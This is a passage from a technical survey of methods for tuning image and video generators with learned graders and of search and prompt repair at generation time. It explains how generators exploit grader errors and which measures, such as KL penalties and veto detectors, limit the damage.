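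Suppose the reference model has an error of 1.0 on both images and $\beta = 10$. Before training, the generator matches the reference model and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the errors to 0.9 on the preferred image and 1.1 on the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.13. But errors of 1.1 and 1.4 give an even lower loss, 0.05, although the generator has become worse at producing the preferred image. The loss here depends only on the gap between the two errors, so a developer should also track the error on preferred images separately.

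The rule needs only the order of the two samples. If people rank the samples, there is no grader to exploit. In a loop, the grader usually ranks them by picking the best and worst of a group. Liu and colleagues found that DPO worked better with fresh samples from the changing generator than with samples from the original one. They also found that too small a $\beta$ could make training collapse. In their comparison, DPO with fresh samples came second to Flow-GRPO.

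### Sending the grader's gradient back

If the grader is a neural network, a developer can compute how a small change in each pixel would change the score. The chain rule extends this calculation to the generator's weights:

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{dx_0}{d\theta}$$

The first factor comes from the grader and the second from the whole denoising process. Training then moves the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score. This direction can be computed from a single sample, without comparing it to a group.

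The second factor is harder to compute because the final image depends on the weights through every denoising step, so the computer has to store or recompute the intermediate results of all of them. The gradient can also become very large or very small, because each step multiplies it. If each of 40 steps multiplies it by 1.1, it grows about 45-fold, and if each multiplies it by 0.9, it shrinks to about 1.5% of its original size.

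DRaFT handles this by sending the gradient back through only the last few steps when the full chain is too expensive. ReFL, which came from the developers of ImageReward, runs the denoising normally to a randomly chosen late step and then estimates the clean image in one jump:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,y)$$

It grades this estimate and sends the gradient back through that single prediction. Zheng and colleagues note that memory limits and unstable gradients restrict such methods to the low-noise steps. Those steps mostly determine texture, so the methods can improve the monkeys' fur more easily than they can add a missing monkey. PRFL's latent grader eases this restriction because it can score a video at any noise level.

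Gradient-based rules need a differentiable grader, such as HPS, PickScore or a vision-language model whose score comes from token probabilities. A count of detected boxes, a number of spelling corrections or a person's vote has no usable gradient. Gradient-based rules are also the most direct way to find a grader's errors, because they follow the pixel changes that raise the score fastest, including changes that people would dislike or not notice.

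### From DDPO to Flow-GRPO

Policy-gradient methods need only the score itself. DDPO, the method that Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats each denoising step as a choice. The sampler adds random noise at every step, so the next mixture $x'$ has a known probability $p_\theta(x'|x_t,y)$. With an advantage $A$ for the finished image, the update favours the steps behind good images by following the gradient

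$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x'|x_t,y)\Big]$$

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, report that DDPO became unstable with more than about 100 prompts.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also a method from language models, calculates each sample's advantage by comparing its score with those of other samples in a group, so it doesn't need a second network to predict the expected score. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied it to flow models in May 2025. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), it has since spread to video, speech and 3D objects.

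Flow models first required a change in sampling, because a plain flow model is deterministic and calculating probabilities for such a process takes a lot of compute. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) traces much of the research on training flow models with fresh samples to this difficulty. Deterministic sampling also limits exploration, because samples vary only with the starting noise.

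Liu and colleagues therefore add noise at each step and correct for it. A step that lowers the noise level from $t$ to $t-\delta$ becomes

$$x' = x_t - \delta\Big[v_\theta + \frac{g_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big] + g_t\sqrt{\delta}\,\epsilon', \qquad g_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

where $\epsilon'$ is fresh noise. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ equals the network's estimate of the noise in the mixture. So the step removes a little more noise than usual and then adds new noise in its place. In theory, the images at every noise level have the same distribution as under deterministic sampling. With 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could not see a difference between the two.

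The setting $a$ controls how much noise the sampler adds. At 0.1, the samples varied too little and the score rose slowly. Training was faster at 0.7, with no further gain at 1.0. Higher values spoiled the images so badly that they all scored zero and training failed.

### The clipped objective

The old and new generators now give each step a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread but different centres, $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_\theta$. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is

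$$\rho = \exp\left(\frac{\|x'-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2 - \|x'-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\,g_t^2\,\delta}\right)$$

Flow-GRPO maximises the average, over all samples and steps, of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big) - \beta\,D_{KL}$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$. If $c = 0.2$ and a sample has an advantage of +1.41, the first term grows as the new generator makes the step more likely, until the ratio reaches 1.2. The term then stays at 1.69, however much further the ratio rises. For a sample with an advantage of −1.41, lowering the ratio below 0.8 brings no further gain. If the ratio moves in the wrong direction, down for a positive advantage or up for a negative one, the objective still pushes it back.

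Clipping is useful because the samples came from the old generator and are a poor guide to one that behaves very differently. But it limits the change only within a round. The next round starts from the new generator, so small permitted changes can add up over many rounds. The KL penalty instead compares every version with the original:

$$D_{KL} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\,g_t^2\,\delta}$$

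Autoregressive generators, which produce an image as a sequence of small pieces, assign a probability to each piece, so they don't need the change in sampling. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes several autoregressive generators that use GRPO.

### Fewer steps, and which steps get the credit

Generating samples takes much of the training time. Liu and colleagues reduced it by using 10 denoising steps during training, while still using 40 in the finished generator. Training was more than four times faster, and the generator reached the same final score. Using five steps didn't reliably save more time.

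The 10-step images had shifted colours and blurred details. They were still useful because the advantage comes from comparing images that all have these flaws, and the one with four monkeys is better than the one with three. This works only if the grader can rank such rough images.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO also give every step the same advantage, even though some of the steps that produce a high-scoring image may be poor. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 prompts with a model trained to compare individual steps. Of the steps this model rated better, 37% came from the image with the lower final score, and 44% of the steps it rated worse came from the image with the higher final score. Some of these conflicts may be the model's own errors, since it is also learned.

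Luo and colleagues responded by grouping neighbouring steps into chunks and computing one averaged probability ratio for each chunk. Training the generator FLUX.1 Dev this way raised its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.69, a small gain over the 0.67 reached with both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO.

Xue and colleagues tested which steps are worth training. The first 30% contributed the most, but training on them alone gave worse results than training on every step. They chose to skip a random 40% of the steps.

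Even with such savings, Flow-GRPO often needs thousands of GPU-hours, according to *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Much of that time goes into samples that Flow-GRPO uses for one update and then discards. OP-GRPO keeps the best old samples and adds one to some of the new groups. It matched Flow-GRPO's final results with 34.2% as many training steps on average.

Old samples came from an older generator, so the objective has to correct for the difference. When Zhang and colleagues put the correction directly into $\rho$, clipping removed more than 40% of the old samples. With a separate correction for the whole sequence of steps, it removed 11.8%. They also leave out the last few denoising steps of old samples. The sampler adds almost no noise in those steps, so the denominator in the formula for $\rho$ is close to zero, and a tiny difference between the generators makes the ratio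 enormous or nearly zero.

### Runs with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval tasks, text rendering, and PickScore, each with and without the KL penalty. They then checked image quality on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts. The table includes DeQA, a model that scores visible flaws such as distortion and damaged texture.

| Training score | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
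|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | GenEval 0.63; text 0.59; PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

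The GenEval runs show the effect most clearly. The runs with and without the penalty both reached a training score of 0.95, so that score alone could not distinguish them. But the DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and stayed almost the same with it. GenEval's detector checks objects, colours and positions, so the generator could get worse at everything else without lowering its training score.

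In the PickScore runs, image quality did not drop without the penalty, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The measures in the table can't detect this because each scores one picture at a time. Liu and colleagues noticed it by comparing pictures for the same prompt, and the penalty prevented it.

The penalty slowed training, but with enough time the penalised runs reached nearly the same training scores as runs without it and kept their image quality, so the penalty did more than stop training early. The weight $\beta$ was 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. Liu and colleagues report occasional exploitation on certain prompts even with the penalty.

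Xue and colleagues left the penalty out of DanceGRPO because it made very little difference to performance. The penalty also made almost no difference to Liu and colleagues' training scores, and the damage from omitting it appeared only in measures that the training didn't use. An unchanged training score is therefore not a good reason to drop the penalty.

The GenEval figure of 0.95 also has a limitation, because the same detector pipeline supplied both the training scores and the test results, although the test prompts were new. Other results suggest that much of the improvement was real. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the generator's accuracy on five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the generator's score for object counts rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while its score for texture fell slightly.

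### When tiny differences drive large updates

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a meaningless gap between scores as influential as a real one, and the problem grows as the generator improves. Scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.071, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If a nearly saturated grader gives 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so the advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last.

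The gap between the best and worst scores is 20 times smaller in the second group, but that group's top sample gets a larger advantage, even if the extra 0.01 is only noise. Noise is harmless only when all the scores are exactly tied, because then every score equals the mean and the advantages are zero.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* that this division contributes to exploitation. They suggest leaving out prompts whose samples all score about the same, using graders that discriminate better, or changing the formula. One alternative formula subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. If the batch consists of the two groups above, the first group's advantages become −2.0, 0, 0 and +2.0, and the second group's become −0.05 three times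 and +0.15. However, this also reduces the influence of small but real differences.

Their own method, SLAS, goes further by raising each difference from the group mean to a power greater than one:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \Delta r_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

The largest differences in the two groups are 0.1 and 0.0075, a ratio of about 13. With $\gamma = 1$ the ratio becomes about 178. SLAS then divides by the batch's standard deviation to keep the size of the updates stable.

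Sun and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev on HPS and CLIP scores. The generator's GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with DanceGRPO and rose to 0.67 with SLAS, the new formula. On long prompts in another benchmark, UniGenBench++, the untrained generator scored 69.2, compared with 68.3 after training with SLAS and 65.7 with DanceGRPO. SLAS did less damage than DanceGRPO but did not clearly improve the generator.

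DanceGRPO doesn't always score 0.54 on GenEval. Xue and colleagues got 0.69 with the same generator and the same two kinds of grader, and Luo and colleagues got 0.67. Sun and colleagues used a public set of prompts, while Xue and colleagues used a carefully selected private set. Prompts and the weights of the graders can evidently matter as much as the formula for the advantage.

### Training on the noising process

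DiffusionNFT, the method of Zheng and colleagues, doesn't need the probabilities of denoising steps. It generates images with any sampler, keeps only the finished images and their scores, and adds fresh noise to them as in ordinary training. For each image it first converts the score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{score}-\text{group mean}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

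An average image gets 0.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest the standard deviation over all prompts as one choice for $Z$, which avoids much of the problem with tiny differences. If $Z = 0.1$, the scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The scores 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 become about 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.54.

The loss then combines the new generator's prediction $v_\theta$ with the prediction $v_{\text{old}}$ of the generator that made the samples:

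$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\|v^+ - (\epsilon - x_0)\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - (\epsilon - x_0)\|^2$$

$$v^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta$$

To see what this does, let $u = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$ be the change in the prediction, and let $e = (\epsilon - x_0) - v_{\text{old}}$ be the old generator's error. Then $v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + bu$ and $v^- = v_{\text{old}} - bu$, and the loss becomes $r\|bu-e\|^2 + (1-r)\|bu+e\|^2$. For a single image it is lowest at

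$$u = \frac{(2r-1)\,e}{b}$$

The prediction moves towards the image when $r = 1$, the same distance away from it when $r = 0$, and not at all when $r = 0.5$. A smaller $b$ gives larger changes. In real training, many images can lead to the same noisy mixture, and the prediction follows their average. Without the second term of the loss, nothing pushes the generator away from bad images, and this is the version that collapsed.

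After each round, the old generator's weights move part of the way towards the new generator's. Replacing the old weights completely gave fast early progress and then instability, while moving them only a tenth of the way each time was slow. Zheng and colleagues start with large moves and make them smaller as training continues.

In tests on single graders, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. It raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score was low because Zheng and colleagues turned off guidance, which most generators use. Guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the model scores 0.63 before DiffusionNFT training, so part of the rise from 0.24 recovered what guidance would have provided. *MeanFlowNFT*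 (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average direction over a longer stretch of denoising.

### Combining several scores

No single grader measures everything people want, so most developers combine several. Adding raw scores works badly because the scales differ. PickScore values are usually above 20 and HPS values below 0.4, so a typical change in PickScore would far outweigh one in HPS. Xue and colleagues instead compute an advantage for each grader and add those. When they trained FLUX on HPS alone, the images looked oily and the GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.56. When they added CLIP as a second grader, the images looked more natural and GenEval rose to 0.69, but HPS improved less.

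In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate combination, with a preference score, two checklist scores and a set of detectors for known faults. They used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, through DiffusionNFT.

The preference score comes from a grader that Ban and colleagues trained on about five million votes from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous outputs. The faithfulness score is the share of "yes" answers to questions about what the prompt requested, with an average of 18 questions per prompt. If a picture has no monkey, the question about the monkey's colour counts as "no". The constraint score checks for things that shouldn't be there, such as scenery behind an object that the user wanted on a plain background.

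A penalty for additions makes sense only for some prompts, so a language model sorts the prompts in advance and the constraint score applies only to strict ones. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model on 89.5% of the strictness decisions.

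The detectors work as a veto. Ban and colleagues first trained without them, examined 205 failures, and wrote detectors for the two recurring faults, garbled lettering and unwanted photorealism. Let $z$ be a score after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Let $V$ be 1 if a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise. The combined score is

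$$R = z_{\text{pref}} - V\max(z_{\text{pref}},0) + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

For example, suppose a picture for a strict prompt has a preference score of 1.2, a faithfulness score of 0.5 and a constraint score of −0.3, for a total of 1.4. If a detector finds garbled lettering, the picture loses the 1.2 and its total falls to 0.2. A faulty picture with a negative preference score keeps that score, and a picture without faults gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its total just by satisfying the detectors. The veto is still fairly mild. If their other scores are equal, a faulty picture with a preference score of zero ranks above a clean one with −0.5.

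Ban and colleagues used Gemini-3.5-flash to compare each trained generator's pictures with the original's on 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often the trained version won. For methods that include a preference grader, it gives the result with the grader from Arena.

| Training scores | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% |
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% |
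| Both, with the constraint score on every prompt | 60.5% |
| Both, with the constraint score on strict prompts only | 64.2% |
| The same, with detectors as a bonus | 52.6% |
| The same, with detectors as a veto | 63.5% |
| Average of the weights from the 64.2% and 63.5% runs | 66.0% |

The detectors didn't improve the overall win rate, but how they were used made a difference of 11 percentage points. Averaging the two generators' weights helped because they often failed on different prompts. One lost clearly to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same.

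These win rates are probably a little too high, because the researchers tested five stages of training in each run and reported the best one on the same prompts. They also ran each experiment only once. Human votes on Arena are better evidence. The final generator's rating there rose from 1133 to 1202, each with a margin of error of about 14 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The voters come from the same site as the grader's training data, so the result reflects that audience's taste.

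Ban and colleagues also tried the combination of scores that Zheng and colleagues had published with DiffusionNFT, which included PickScore, HPS, CLIP, GenEval and text accuracy. The generator trained on these scores won only 29% of comparisons with the original generator. The 66% run used the same update rule, so the difference came from the choice of scores and prompts.

### Choosing between the rules

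Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on HPS with four rules. The HPS score rose from 0.239 to 0.241 with a form of DPO that used fresh samples, to 0.297 with DDPO, to 0.357 with ReFL and to 0.365 with DanceGRPO. Because HPS was also the training grader, these figures measure how strongly each rule pushes up the grader's score, which is useful with a good grader but risky with a poor one. DPO did poorly here but came second in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, so its performance probably depends heavily on the settings.

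The ratings for exposure to exploitation in the table below are judgements based on how each rule uses the score. They assume the same imperfect grader for every rule and no safeguards except those the table mentions.

| Rule | Cost | Differentiable grader? | Samples per prompt | Exposure to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the best sample | Simple updates, but most samples go unused | No | A group, such as 24 | Moderate: the winner may be the sample the grader overrates most |
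| Diffusion-DPO | Low with existing pairs; higher with fresh samples | No | Two, often the best and worst of a group | Low with human labels; moderate when a grader chooses the pairs |
| ReFL, DRaFT | Few samples, but high memory use for each | Yes | One | High: the update follows the grader's gradient directly |
| DDPO | High, and unstable with many prompts | No | One or more | Moderate to high |
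| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Often thousands of GPU-hours | No | A group; 24 in Flow-GRPO | High without a KL penalty; lower with one |
| DiffusionNFT | 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in its developers' tests | No | A group; 24 in the original tests | High: gradual replacement slows the drift from the original generator but doesn't limit it |

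## Using a grader at generation time, with the generator left unchanged

Every rule in the previous section changes the generator's weights. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and use the grader each time someone asks for a picture, either to choose among several samples or to find out what is wrong with one and try again. This needs no training run, and it works with commercial generators whose weights aren't available. But the system has to do the extra sampling and grading for every picture.

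### Best-of-N and search over noise

Best-of-N selection generates N samples for a prompt, grades them and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the prompt is for a picture of four monkeys, the generator draws the right number 20% of the time, and the grader always recognises a correct picture. The chance that at least one of N samples is correct is $1 - 0.8^N$, which is 59% for four samples and 97% for sixteen. If the generator gets the count right only once in a thousand pictures, the chance with sixteen samples is 1.6%.

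Returns also diminish for ordinary prompts. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, generated 500 samples for each of 200 prompts and found that the best score among N samples grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Going from 10 samples to 100 raises the best score about as much as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as many extra samples.

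*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) was the first systematic study of this kind of search for diffusion models. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the picture, so the search is over noise samples. The study compared best-of-N, which draws unrelated noise samples, with two more elaborate methods. Zero-order search starts from one noise sample, tries a few others close to it, moves to the best of them and repeats. Search over paths denoises a few samples part of the way, adds fresh noise in several ways, denoises again and keeps the most promising versions.

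Best-of-N, the simplest method, did best. With FLUX.1-dev and enough computation for 96 pictures per prompt, it raised the average rating given by a separate language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 84.3 to 88.2 out of 100. Zero-order search reached 87.3 and search over paths reached 86.8.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* that two search methods that grade unfinished pictures matched the quality of best-of-N with less computation. The breadth-first method drops low-scoring samples partway through denoising and continues the high-scoring ones. The depth-first method follows one sample and returns it to a noisier stage whenever its score falls below a threshold.

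The disagreement is partly about what counts as computation. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flash-BoN* that most comparisons count passes through the generator and ignore the time the grader takes. In their test on the generator Wan2.1 1.3B, breadth-first search was slightly ahead of best-of-N when they counted generator passes, but best-of-N was ahead when they measured total running time. Their own method uses the time to try more candidates. It makes rough drafts by stopping the denoising early and skipping some of the network's layers, grades the drafts, and finishes only the highest-graded one.

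Guided search has a clearer advantage in autoregressive generators. Riise and colleagues used Infinity-2B, which builds a picture in 13 stages from coarse to fine. Their beam search keeps the best few partial pictures at each stage and tries several continuations of each, so many candidates share their early stages. Producing 195 candidates for grading took 1,365 passes through the generator, compared with 2,535 for 195 independent pictures, and beam search usually achieved higher scores.

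### Selecting with one grader and measuring with another

Searching for high-scoring outputs can exploit a grader's errors even though the generator never changes. If sixteen pictures are equally good and the grader's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.18 too high on average, because selection favours pictures that the grader overrates. If the errors are systematic, such as a bias toward glossy lighting, selection also changes what the chosen pictures look like.

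Ma and colleagues tested this by selecting pictures with one grader and measuring them with others. The table shows their best-of-N results for FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench.

| Grader used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIP | ImageReward | Gemini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
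| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Each grader produced the largest gain on its own score. Selecting images for aesthetics lowered the match with the prompt, and selecting for CLIP lowered the aesthetic score. The losses were larger on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures follow detailed prompts. Selecting for aesthetics reduced the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting with ImageReward raised it to 0.74.

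In a larger search, Riise and colleagues chose the best of 390 pictures by aesthetic score. This raised the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 7.19 but lowered CLIP from 0.71 to 0.67 and ImageReward from 0.94 to 0.87. Most of the decline had already occurred with 54 pictures, when the aesthetic score was 6.92, CLIP 0.68 and ImageReward 0.88. A developer tracking only the aesthetic score would have missed the decline in the other two.

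Best-of-N limits the damage from the grader's mistakes because it delivers only pictures the unchanged generator could have made. It can make any particular kind of picture at most N times more common. If a flaw that fools the grader appears in one picture in 10,000, best-of-100 can deliver it at most 1% of the time. Training has no such limit, and neither do methods that push a picture along the grader's gradient during denoising. Zhang and colleagues note that the naive version of these gradient methods can produce adversarial images, which score well for reasons unrelated to quality.

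Combining graders helps if each is relevant to the task. The combination of three got the highest ratings from Gemini on DrawBench, but ImageReward alone beat it in every category of T2I-CompBench, where the aesthetic predictor hurt results. But ImageReward isn't always the best choice. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) describes a network that predicts a grader's score from the starting noise, so the system can choose the noise before generating anything. Its gains under HPSv2 and PickScore carried over to other preference graders more often than its gains under ImageReward did.

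### What a better grader costs

In tests by Riise and colleagues, generating a picture took 800 milliseconds. Grading it took 25 milliseconds with ImageReward and 500 with a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The slower grader was worth the extra time for spatial relations, such as a giraffe to the right of another object. Choosing the best of 195 candidates raised the spatial score from 0.26 to 0.36 with the vision-language model, but only to 0.27 with ImageReward. ImageReward was slightly better on colour, shape and texture.

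Vision-language graders often give tied scores, which is a problem for selection too. When Rawal and colleagues had one score candidates from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place, and about 30% had at least 20 candidates sharing the top score. They therefore discard the lower half by score and have the model compare the remaining candidates in pairs. For 100 candidates, their default settings require 100 single scores and 375 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons.

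Another way to save time is to grade the generator's internal signals instead of the finished picture. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VHS, a grader that does this for SANA-Sprint, which can generate a picture in one step. VHS grades the output of an early layer, so only the winning candidate has to go through the remaining layers and the decoder. Generating and grading a candidate took 102 milliseconds with VHS, compared with 277 with a grader that needs the finished picture.

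With 550 milliseconds per prompt, VHS could choose among four candidates and reached 78.1% on GenEval, while the ordinary grader could choose between two and reached 75.4%. At 1,650 milliseconds the gap was only half a point. Both graders learned from labels produced by GenEval's own automatic scorer, so comparing them is fair, but the gain over the 71.6% scored without selection probably overstates the improvement people would see. SANA-1.5, a related generator that spends the time on several steps instead of extra candidates, scored 78.8% in about 1,100 milliseconds without a grader, the same as the ordinary grader scored when it chose among four candidates.

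### Repairing the prompt

If a prompt asks for four monkeys and every candidate image shows three, selecting the best candidate cannot correct the count. A vision-language model can instead identify the error and rewrite the prompt, for example by describing the position of each monkey.

*VQQA* (Song, Pfister and Song, 2026) applies this to video. A vision-language model writes questions about the clip and the prompt, answers each with a score from 0 to 100, and rewrites the prompt to address the lowest scores. After several rounds, it rates every clip against the original prompt and returns the one with the highest rating.

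On T2V-CompBench, a benchmark for videos that combine several objects, actions and attributes, four rounds of VQQA raised CogVideoX-5B's score from 41.9 to 53.5. Picking the best of five clips made from the original prompt gave 48.7 with the strongest grader tested. Rewriting the prompt without using the video gave 48.6, so a good part of VQQA's gain could come from better-written prompts. VQQA also raised the score of Google's closed generator Veo 3.1 from 55.9 to 61.8, compared with 59.5 for best-of-five.

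Rewriting the prompt can help only if the generator can follow the new wording. The motion score rose by about one point with CogVideoX-5B and by more than eight with Veo 3.1.

Rewritten prompts can also drift from the request. Delivering the last clip instead of the one that best matched the original prompt lowered the score by about one point, and choosing the clip by averaging the answers to the detailed questions lowered it by 1.9 points. Song and colleagues also showed the overall rating to the model that rewrites the prompt. The average score fell slightly and the counting score fell from 52.3 to 48.7. They attribute these drops to the model optimizing for the overall rating instead of fixing specific faults.

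### ImageRSI: fixed requirements and localized repair

VQQA starts from scratch with each request. *ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two ways of learning from earlier requests: a library of repairs and a retrained grader, called the judge. The generator stays unchanged.

The system first turns the request into a list of requirements, such as objects, counts, positions and exact wording. This list stays fixed through every round. Otherwise the system could accept the wrong number of monkeys by dropping the requirement for four.

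The judge then scores the picture from 1 to 5 on alignment with the request ($A$), factual faithfulness ($F$), visible quality ($Q$), aesthetics ($E$) and physical plausibility ($P$). If the judge is equally confident in all five, the total for a picture made from text alone is

$$S = \frac{0.40A + 0.20F + 0.25Q + 0.20E + 0.15P}{1.20}$$

The system accepts a picture if $S$ is at least 4.5 and no veto applies. A quality score of 3 or below is a veto, and so is an alignment score of 3 or below, unless the system has low confidence in its interpretation of the request. Without the vetoes, a picture with a quality score of 3 and fives for everything else would pass, because its $S$ is 4.58.

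If the picture fails, the system rewrites the prompt to address the fault. In one example, the request was for a desert petrol station with the full Shell emblem in two places, but the first picture showed the shell without the name. The new prompt stated the fault, and the negative prompt, which lists what the generator should avoid, included "graphic only, no text". The second picture met all nine requirements on the checklist. The system makes at most two repairs. If it accepts none of the pictures, it delivers the one with the highest score.

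A second attempt might succeed by luck, so Han and colleagues compared several ways of making a second attempt, using 431 requests and the generator Wan2.7-Image. For each request, every method started from the same first picture and could make one more if the judge rejected it. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked the final picture against a list of requirements, and the request counted as a success only if the picture met all of them.

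| How the system makes the second picture | Success rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| No second picture | 53.4% | – |
| Same prompt again; the judge picks the better of the two | 55.0% | 1.6 |
| Rewrite, knowing only that the first picture failed | 56.6% | 3.2 |
| Rewrite to fix the specific fault, without fixed requirements | 57.8% | 4.4 |
| Rewrite to fix the specific fault, with fixed requirements | 65.7% | 12.3 |

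Best-of-two rescued a net seven requests, compared with 53 for the full method. Most of the gain disappeared when the requirements weren't held fixed, so knowing the fault was not enough by itself. One likely reason is that a rewrite aimed at one fault can easily lose something that was right in the first picture.

Wan2.7-Image satisfied only 38.3% of the requests when it received them directly. Interpreting the request, looking up facts and using the library raised that by about 15 percentage points for the first pictures, before any repair.

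### The library of repairs

Each entry in ImageRSI's library describes a change to the prompt, when to use it, when not to, and its known side effects. One entry, for example, replaces "nearby" with a named reference object and a direction.

To test an entry, the system generates pairs of pictures from the same random seed, one with the change and one without, and a model scores them without labels showing which is which. The entry must help in at least two of three or more trials, with an average gain of at least 0.05, and then in at least one of two or more further trials. The system rejects the entry if it does harm in any trial. A useless entry that helped or harmed at random would pass five such trials about 3% of the time.

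The full method succeeded on 55.7% of requests with an empty library, 56.8% with 131 entries, 61.3% with 266 and 65.7% with all 527. The 12.3-point gain from repair was measured with the full library, so the experiments don't show how much repair would add without it.

Two facts call for caution about the library's own 10-point gain. Han and colleagues drew one candidate entry from each of 530 requests and kept 527, so the admission tests rejected almost nothing. The entries were also based on verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that measured the final results. Although the test requests were new, the entries could still reflect what this particular model tends to accept.

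*COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system with a weaker test for storing new procedures but a better final measure. The system edits the generator's whole workflow, including sampling settings and add-on modules, and only 39% of its edits changed the prompt. It stores a new procedure if its own average score on three prompts it invents doesn't fall. Two people rated 2,400 pictures from 1 to 5, and the average rating rose from 3.65 to 4.49 with one generator and from 4.26 to 4.53 with another. The baseline made a single attempt without feedback, so these gains reflect the combined effect of repair and stored procedures.

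### Retraining the judge

Han and colleagues also retrained the judge, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on pictures from the system's own attempts. Another model supplied the correct scores and reasons. They first trained the judge to imitate these, then trained it with GRPO on different requests, giving it an especially low reward when it accepted a picture that clearly violated the request.

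The test used MindBench, a set of 500 requests that require knowledge or reasoning, with Qwen-Image-2.0 as the generator and the library held fixed. The error column shows the average distance from the teacher model's scores on 90 pictures.

| Judge | Error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.598 | 38.6% |
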